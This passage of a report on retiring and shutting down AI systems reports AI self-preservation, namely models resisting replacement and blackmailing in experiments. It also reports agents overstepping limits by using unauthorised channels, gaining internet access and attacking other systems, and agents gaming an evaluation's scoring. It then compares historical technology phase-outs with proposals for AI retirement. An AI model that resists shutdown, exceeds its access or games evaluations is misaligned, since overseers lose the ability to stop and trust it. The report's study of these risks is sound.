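OpenAI's July 2026 incident followed a similar pattern on a larger scale. OpenAI reported that several models in a cybersecurity evaluation communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems. METR investigated independently in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI listed persistence on tasks that seemed impossible and agents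 adopting one another's goals among the causes, but did not list a wish to stay in service.

A reckless model can still be hard to stop, because it may treat a shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task. The maths experiment suggests the danger is greatest in the middle of a task. It should be small in an ordinary retirement, when a provider lets work finish and then stops accepting requests. Experience with retiring older technologies therefore applies fairly well to planned retirement, but less well to an emergency shutdown of agents that are still working.

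Developers have made some progress on recklessness. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

### Keeping the ability to stop a system

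OpenAI has stopped its own work several times. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards. From September 20 to October 1 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's current system. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and a central control can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

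People still have to decide to give the order. Under procedures that Fortune (2026) described in August, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run. The decision could therefore take an hour, compared with about half a minute for the halt itself. An hour is short compared with the length of Anthropic's incidents, but it starts only when the monitoring tools detect the problem. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

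Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct requires its models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal (September 2026). A similar instruction produced full compliance in DeepMind's test, but Microsoft wants its rule to hold whatever a customer's instructions say. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, so nobody yet knows how well it works. The company plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

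A halt order works even if a model would resist it, as long as the model runs on computers the company controls. Training a model to follow a code of conduct matters more once the model acts on other people's systems, where no central control can stop everything it has started.

### Whether gentler retirement would help

Anthropic hopes that its commitments to keep retired models' weights and interview the models, along with better training, will reduce shutdown avoidance. If a model cares about its own future, a believable promise to preserve it could reduce what it loses by accepting shutdown. The promise would have less effect on a model that only wanted to finish its current task.

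The most direct evidence comes from Migliarini and colleagues, who changed how the instructions described the replacement. The table gives self-preservation rates for two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3-30B.

| What the researchers added to the instructions | Version without extended reasoning | Version with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 33% |
| The other system is a competitor | 81% | 39% |
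| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 68% | 17% |
| The company's interests come before the model's own | 48% | 27% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32% | 3% |

Describing the new model as a continuation of the old one lowered the rate from 33 to 17 per cent, but telling the model to accept replacement lowered it much more. The first drop is also uncertain, because the reasoning version's starting rate varied by about 15 points between repeated runs. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when its successor had different values, which also suggests that continuity between models matters. In DeepMind's test, though, models with clear instructions complied even when they expected to be wiped, so a harsh description made no difference.

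None of these experiments tested Anthropic's actual commitments. Haiku 4.5, the first Claude model that never resorted to blackmail in the test, came out in October 2025, a month before Anthropic published the commitments. The company credits changes in training for the improvement. A fair test would compare the behavior of models that know about preserved weights and exit interviews with that of models that expect deletion.

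Reassurance also has to be believable. Some models in the blackmail experiment doubted an email that said their successor had the same priorities, and a false promise could make later true ones less effective. Migliarini and colleagues warn that a comforting description might make a model look safe without changing what caused the resistance. Keeping weights and holding interviews are cheap enough to try before it is clear whether they work, but they suit planned retirements, where the risk of resistance already seems lowest. A developer that has to stop a dangerous agent at once has no time for an interview and may not be able to promise that the model will run again.

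## How other technologies were retired on purpose, and the proposals for AI

Governments have ended the use of several technologies that people depended on, and they sometimes require a retirement plan before anyone builds one. Nuclear power stations, ozone-depleting chemicals, leaded petrol and satellites are among the best-documented cases. Some people now propose similar arrangements for AI, most of them untried.

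### Nuclear power stations

The designers of the first nuclear power stations gave little thought to taking them apart. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Decommissioning Nuclear Facilities*, Britain's early Magnox reactors, which contain large amounts of graphite, cost at least five times as much to decommission per unit of capacity as water-cooled reactors and leave ten times as much waste. The association represents the nuclear industry, so it has little reason to exaggerate these figures.

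Removing the fuel takes away about 99 per cent of a closed reactor's radioactivity. The owner can then dismantle the plant within about a decade or seal it for 40 to 60 years while much of the remaining radioactivity decays. Waiting makes the work safer, but the people who know the plant leave, and new rules may raise the cost. Owners worldwide have retired more than 220 power reactors and fully dismantled about 25 of them.

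Since 1988, American regulators have required anyone applying to operate a reactor to show how they will pay for its decommissioning. Most owners build up a trust fund while the plant is earning money. They must finish decommissioning within 60 years of closure. Maine Yankee, a fairly large reactor, cost about $500 million to dismantle, as its owner had budgeted.

Estimates of decommissioning costs can still be far off. The owner of Crystal River 3 in Florida expected to spend $1.18 billion over 60 years, while the trust fund earned interest. It expected immediate dismantling to cost $994 million, with customers paying $195 million of that because the fund would have less time to grow. In 2020 the state approved a contract to finish demolition by 2027 for a fixed $540 million, which the fund covered in full.

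Money has not solved the problem of used fuel, which American plants still store on site because the government has no permanent place to put it. Some closures have also proved premature. A company bought the Palisades reactor, which shut down in May 2022, to decommission it, but in 2025 regulators approved a licence transfer so that it could restart. An owner who has not yet dismantled a reactor can reverse the closure, much as an AI company can bring back a retired model if it keeps the weights.

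### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays, but they also depleted the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century, and they later agreed to a complete phase-out on a faster timetable. The amended text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required richer countries to cut consumption to 25 per cent of its 1986 level from 1994 and to zero from 1996, except for uses that all the parties agreed were essential.

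Tightening the limits was fairly easy. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can change the limits on a listed chemical, provided it includes most developing countries and most other parties. The change binds all parties six months after they receive formal notice, without each parliament having to ratify it.

Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay their own cuts by ten years. Factories elsewhere could keep supplying these countries, in shrinking amounts, until the end of 2009. The treaty states that the countries' ability to comply would depend on money and technology from richer ones.

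Trade rules discouraged countries from staying out of the treaty. From 1990 the parties banned CFC imports from countries that hadn't joined, and from 1993 they banned exports to them. A country that obeyed the limits without joining could ask for an exemption if it supplied data showing that it complied.

The limits covered making and trading the chemicals but exempted any already inside finished products, so a family could keep its old refrigerator until it wore out. This made the phase-out much cheaper and easier to enforce, though old equipment kept leaking.

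Many manufacturers switched to substitutes called hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed to limit these too, and richer countries must cut them to 15 per cent of a baseline level by 2036.

### Leaded petrol

Lead was first added to petrol in 1922, and by the 1970s almost all petrol contained it, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Lead improved engine performance but caused heart disease and harmed children's brains. West Germany limited lead in petrol from 1972, and in 1973 the United States ordered refiners to reduce it. American petrol stations soon had to sell unleaded petrol as well, because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars.

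The American ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took full effect in 1996, and the European Union's in 2000. UNEP states that most high-income countries had prohibited it by the 1980s, which is too early a date for these two, among the largest markets. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. A partnership of governments, companies and campaigners then helped 86 of them to switch, partly by investing in refineries, while local oil dealers and lead producers resisted. In Ghana, tests that found high levels of lead in people's blood made the government more determined to switch.

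Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol in 2006. Algeria was the last country to give it up. Its government announced the decision in June 2021 and planned to continue sales until the end of the year, but stocks ran out in July, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

The world took about fifty years to give up leaded petrol after the first national limits, whereas nearly all CFC production ended 23 years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Unleaded petrol was available for almost all of those fifty years. Countries that switched late lacked suitable refineries, and no treaty set them a deadline or restricted their trade. The comparison isn't exact, because far fewer companies made CFCs than refined oil.

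### Satellites

A dead satellite 800 kilometres up can stay in orbit for decades or longer, and a collision can break it into thousands of fragments. American regulators used to expect operators to remove satellites from low orbit (below 2,000 kilometres) within 25 years of the end of their missions. In September 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites, cut this to five years for satellites launched from late September 2024.

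An operator has to explain in its licence application how it will dispose of the satellite. It usually reserves some fuel that could have extended the mission and uses it to lower the orbit, so that the satellite burns up in the atmosphere. The rule also covers foreign satellites whose operators want to serve American customers, but not those of countries and companies that don't need the American market.

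A retirement plan fails if the operator has used up the resources it was supposed to save for it. In 2012 the broadcaster DISH agreed to move an old satellite, which was in a much higher orbit, 300 kilometres out of the way at retirement. Ten years later DISH found that the satellite had too little fuel left and moved it only 122 kilometres. In 2023, when it was too late to correct the mistake, the FCC fined the company $150,000, its first such penalty.

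### What the four retirements have in common

In each case there was some substitute, at least one fixed date, someone who had to pay, and a way for outsiders to check.

| Technology | Substitute | Date | Who pays | How outsiders check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power stations | Other power stations | In the United States, 60 years after closure | Owners, mostly with money from customers | Inspectors measure the radiation that remains |
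| CFCs | Other chemicals, some of them harmful | 1996 in richer countries, 2010 elsewhere | Manufacturers and buyers, with aid for poorer countries | Reports on production, and licences for trade |
| Leaded petrol | Unleaded petrol | Different in each country | Refiners and motorists, with some aid | Tests of fuel and blood |
| Satellites | A newer satellite, if customers still need the service | Five years after the mission ends | Operators, in fuel and shorter missions | Radar tracking |

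Four successful cases cannot prove that these conditions are enough. Some attempts failed, and *From terminating to transforming* (Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2021) cites Sweden, which reversed its decision to phase out nuclear power. The paper argues that the availability of alternatives helps to set the pace of change, but that replacing one component can leave the larger problem in place. Britain, for example, stopped burning coal for electricity partly by relying on natural gas. Similarly, a company that replaces a retired AI model with the same provider's next one is as dependent on that provider as before.

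*Phase-out*, a larger review by Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues, supports the need for deadlines and compulsion. It examined 870 publications from 1970 onwards. About half described policy instruments, most often laws, bans and other uses of state authority, followed by planning tools such as timetables and reporting. Few studies had compared how well these instruments worked, so the review cannot rank them. It also found that a phase-out affecting a single industry often meets strong opposition, because the losses fall on a few well-organised companies. Governments have responded with compensation and retraining.

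A ban can begin before a good substitute is ready. The European Union phased out traditional light bulbs between 2009 and 2012, although the energy-saving lamps then on sale were slow to light up and contained mercury. LED lamps became a good alternative only later, according to *The incandescent light bulb phase-out* (2021), a study of about 230 policy documents. People could put up with poor lamps for a few years, but a hospital could not do the same with a poor substitute for a system that monitors patients.

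Light bulbs were also an unusually easy case, because the lamp industry supported the change. *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem* (Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser, 2014) uses the case to identify what governments must do to end a technology. They must persuade people that there is a problem, keep it on the political agenda, hold a coalition together, choose instruments and make a binding decision. Afterwards they must manage what remains, which the paper calls "aftercare". This can make the work of ending a technology last longer than the earlier work of governing it. Some countries, for example, still use the pesticide DDT against disease-carrying insects long after banning it on farms.

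### Retirement funds and time limits for agents

The table sets five proposals for AI against the same conditions.

| Proposal | Substitute | Date | Who pays | How outsiders check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and fund before launch | Named in the plan | A planned end, or an earlier trigger | The developer or buyer | Auditors inspect the fund |
| Limited lifespans for agents | A person takes over or renews the agent | After a set number of steps | Users, through interruptions | Labels and activity logs |
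| Sunset plans for AI companions | Hard to provide | A published notice period | The company | Anyone can read the plan |
| Shutdown drills | Whatever people can manage with for a few minutes | Every six months | Providers and users | Regulators see whether services stop |
| International shutdown | None guaranteed | Set by the emergency | Everyone who relies on the systems | No reliable way for private copies |

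Frimpong's protocol for withdrawing AI systems begins with the conditions that would trigger a withdrawal. Australian government agencies must already write a decommissioning plan. Nuclear regulation suggests adding a fund reserved for retirement costs. Before launch, a developer would estimate the cost of notifying users, moving their data and correcting any harm, then pay into a trust or buy a guarantee from an insurer. Contributions could rise with sales, since nobody knows at launch how many people will depend on a product.

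An insurer would need a way to measure risk. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes basing premiums on an agent's degree of agency, meaning how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. Its method measures and adjusts these properties through the model's internal activity. Regulators could also set lower limits on agency in some fields than in others. An agent that pursues its goals persistently may be harder to stop, so a higher premium would be reasonable. But an insurer would need the provider's help to examine a hosted model, and someone who downloads an open-weight model could undo the adjustments.

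A fund costs little if the plan is only to store weights, but much more if thousands of organisations need temporary staff. Small developers might be unable to afford it. Money cannot retrieve copied weights, so a fund for an open-weight model could pay for defences and compensation but not for full withdrawal.

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, would make AI agents stop running by default. In *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview, he worries about agents that keep running after their owners have forgotten them. Someone could pay for ten years of computing in advance, or spend $500 on an agent that harasses an enemy online, and then lose interest. He compares such agents to space junk, which nobody is responsible for removing.

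His remedy comes from the internet, where each packet of data carries a counter called "time to live". Every router that forwards the packet subtracts one, and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero, so lost packets cannot circulate forever. An agent would likewise stop after a certain number of steps and stay stopped until a person restarted it. A label would state the limit, and a website might be suspicious of an agent with permission for a million steps.

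The main drawback is that renewal requests interrupt people. If an agent asks too often, they will approve the requests without looking, as Zittrain says they already do when an app requests permissions. The limit also has to cover any helpers an agent starts. If an agent with 500 steps could launch ten copies with 500 each, the group would have 5,500, so copies should share the original allowance.

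The internet's counter works because routers everywhere enforce it. Nobody does the same for agents, and a person running an open-weight model could remove the limit and the label. Zittrain suggests rewarding people who label their agents by capping their liability for harm. That might encourage labelling, but victims would bear any losses above the cap. A label also needs to lead to someone responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes tying an agent or its actions to the legal identity of a person or company. Regulators would start with little information. According to AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents*, until recently there was no reliable public information even on which organisations were building agents.

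### Sunset plans for AI companions

A step limit would be little help for a companion chatbot, since the user may not want it to end at all. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists two opposite problems. A company can discontinue a companion at any time, which the paper calls vulnerability to product sunsetting. If it doesn't, the relationship has no natural end, and some users feel guilty about leaving. One Replika user stopped talking to the chatbot for a day while worrying about what would become of it if he could no longer log in.

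Knox and colleagues present their account of causes and harms as hypotheses for others to test. Still, the protests over GPT-4o are a good reason to plan for retiring companion chatbots. A company could publish a sunset plan when it launches one, with a minimum notice period, a way to save conversations and a promise that the chatbot will not plead with users to stay. It might also give the relationship a gentler ending. Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, distressed many children when they died of neglect, but some that were well cared for found a partner and left.

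Such a plan is easy to publish but harder to carry out once a company has run out of money. In December 2024 Embodied, the maker of a $799 companion robot for children called Moxie, announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through. The robots were going to stop working because they relied on the company's online service, but Embodied then developed software that let owners run them without it. A fund held by a third party could pay for several months of service, but its terms would also have to allow an immediate stop if the companion was encouraging users to harm themselves.

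### Shutdown drills and an international switch

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, proposes ways to stop AI at three levels. Companies could quickly halt their own systems. A government could stop several companies at once. If a national leader had evidence that a system trained with a certain amount of computing power was catastrophically dangerous, other leaders would shut down every system trained with a similar amount. To test these arrangements, all advanced AI services would stop for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that did not comply.

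ControlAI gives no estimate of the cost. Ten minutes of downtime a year is short for an online service, since a provider that promises 99.9 per cent availability can be down for almost nine hours a year. But ordinary failures rarely affect every provider at once. An agent controlling equipment or moving money might also stop halfway through an action, and a customer could need hours to fix the problem.

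Some services cannot safely pause for five minutes. Regulators could require them to run a simpler backup during the drill, or exempt them, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol exempted essential uses of CFCs. A backup is safer in the long run, because exemptions would leave the most important systems untested. The drill would also be a poor test of dependence, since most office workers could wait five minutes for a chatbot.

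A drill could confirm that OpenAI's central halt control, or a rival's, worked as intended. It would not reach open-weight models on private computers.

The international switch faces a harder problem because leaders who received a warning about AI would have to decide whether to believe a rival who might gain from their shutdown, and they would also need a more reliable measure than training computation. ControlAI compares the switch to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which both sides test every hour. But the hotline carries messages and has never let either government disable the other's weapons.

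Participating countries could adapt the Montreal Protocol's trade rules by refusing to sell chips to outsiders or buy AI services from them. This would put pressure on a country that imports its chips, but much less on one that makes its own. A country could also gain a great deal by keeping its most capable AI running during a long shutdown elsewhere, whereas countries outside the protocol gained little from continuing to use old refrigerants. The five-minute drills are therefore much easier to agree on than an open-ended shutdown, because they are too short to give anyone a lasting advantage.

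### An agent that handles benefit claims

A single organisation can do much of this without waiting for a treaty. Suppose a public agency receives 10,000 benefit claims a month and buys an AI agent to decide the 8,000 simplest. The agency keeps 20 caseworkers, each able to decide 200 claims a month. Ten handle the other 2,000 claims, and ten check the agent's work and hear challenges. These figures are invented, but any agency could do the same calculation with its own.

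The agency plans for the agent's retirement before it buys the agent. If the agent stopped, the 20 caseworkers could together decide 4,000 of the 10,000 claims each month, so the agency would need 30 more people for the other 6,000. It expects to need them for four months while it hires staff or tests a new system. At $5,000 a month each, they would cost $600,000. Reviewing past decisions and closing the system would cost another $100,000 each, for a total of $800,000. The agent would decide 384,000 claims over a planned service life of four years, so retirement adds about $2 to the cost of each claim.

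The agency sets aside an equal share of the money every month. The system might fail before the fund is full, so the contract requires the supplier to guarantee the rest if a fault in the agent causes the withdrawal. The supplier must also hand over a record of every decision, including the documents the agent used, the rule it applied, its reasons and the version of the model. The agency cannot count on running an old claim through the same model again, since the provider may have retired that model.

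Before the agent starts, staff write down how they currently decide claims. The agent gets at most 60 steps for each claim, after which the claim goes to a person. Its permission to work expires every month, and a named manager renews it only after caseworkers have checked 300 of its decisions. Staff work without it for one day a year. When the provider retires the underlying model in the second year, the agency tests the replacement on 1,000 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows.

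In month 26, the monthly check shows that the agent has been wrongly refusing people with irregular earnings. The manager cancels the agent's access to the agency's systems, so stopping it doesn't depend on its cooperation. Payments to existing claimants continue because a separate program makes them. Unfinished claims go back to caseworkers, who treat the agent's notes as unverified.

The extra staff, mostly former caseworkers on a call-up list, start two weeks later. By then about 3,000 claims are waiting. The agency makes provisional payments to people in urgent need and accepts that it will not recover all the overpayments. Its fund contains about $433,000, and the supplier's guarantee covers the other $367,000.

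The agent has decided 208,000 claims by this point. If it refused 15 per cent of them, and a tenth of the refusals involved irregular earnings, caseworkers have 3,120 refusals to review. That is about 16 months' work for one person, or a little over three months for five, and costs about $78,000. The agency pays what it owes without waiting for people to complain. It also traces refusals it passed on to other bodies, such as a housing office, and asks each body to confirm that it has corrected its records.

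This plan would fail if every agency in the country lost the same model on the same day. Fifty agencies of this size would need 1,500 experienced caseworkers at once, and many of their call-up lists would contain the same names. A national government would have to keep a larger reserve of staff or make sure agencies did not all rely on one model.

Technical staff then delete the agent's access keys, cancel its scheduled tasks and remove the steps in office procedures that relied on its results. The supplier deletes its copies of claimants' data once investigators have what they need. The agency keeps the decision records until the last challenge and repayment are settled, then erases the personal details. It permanently keeps a short record of what the agent did, why it stopped, how many people it wrongly refused, what they received and who approved the closure.
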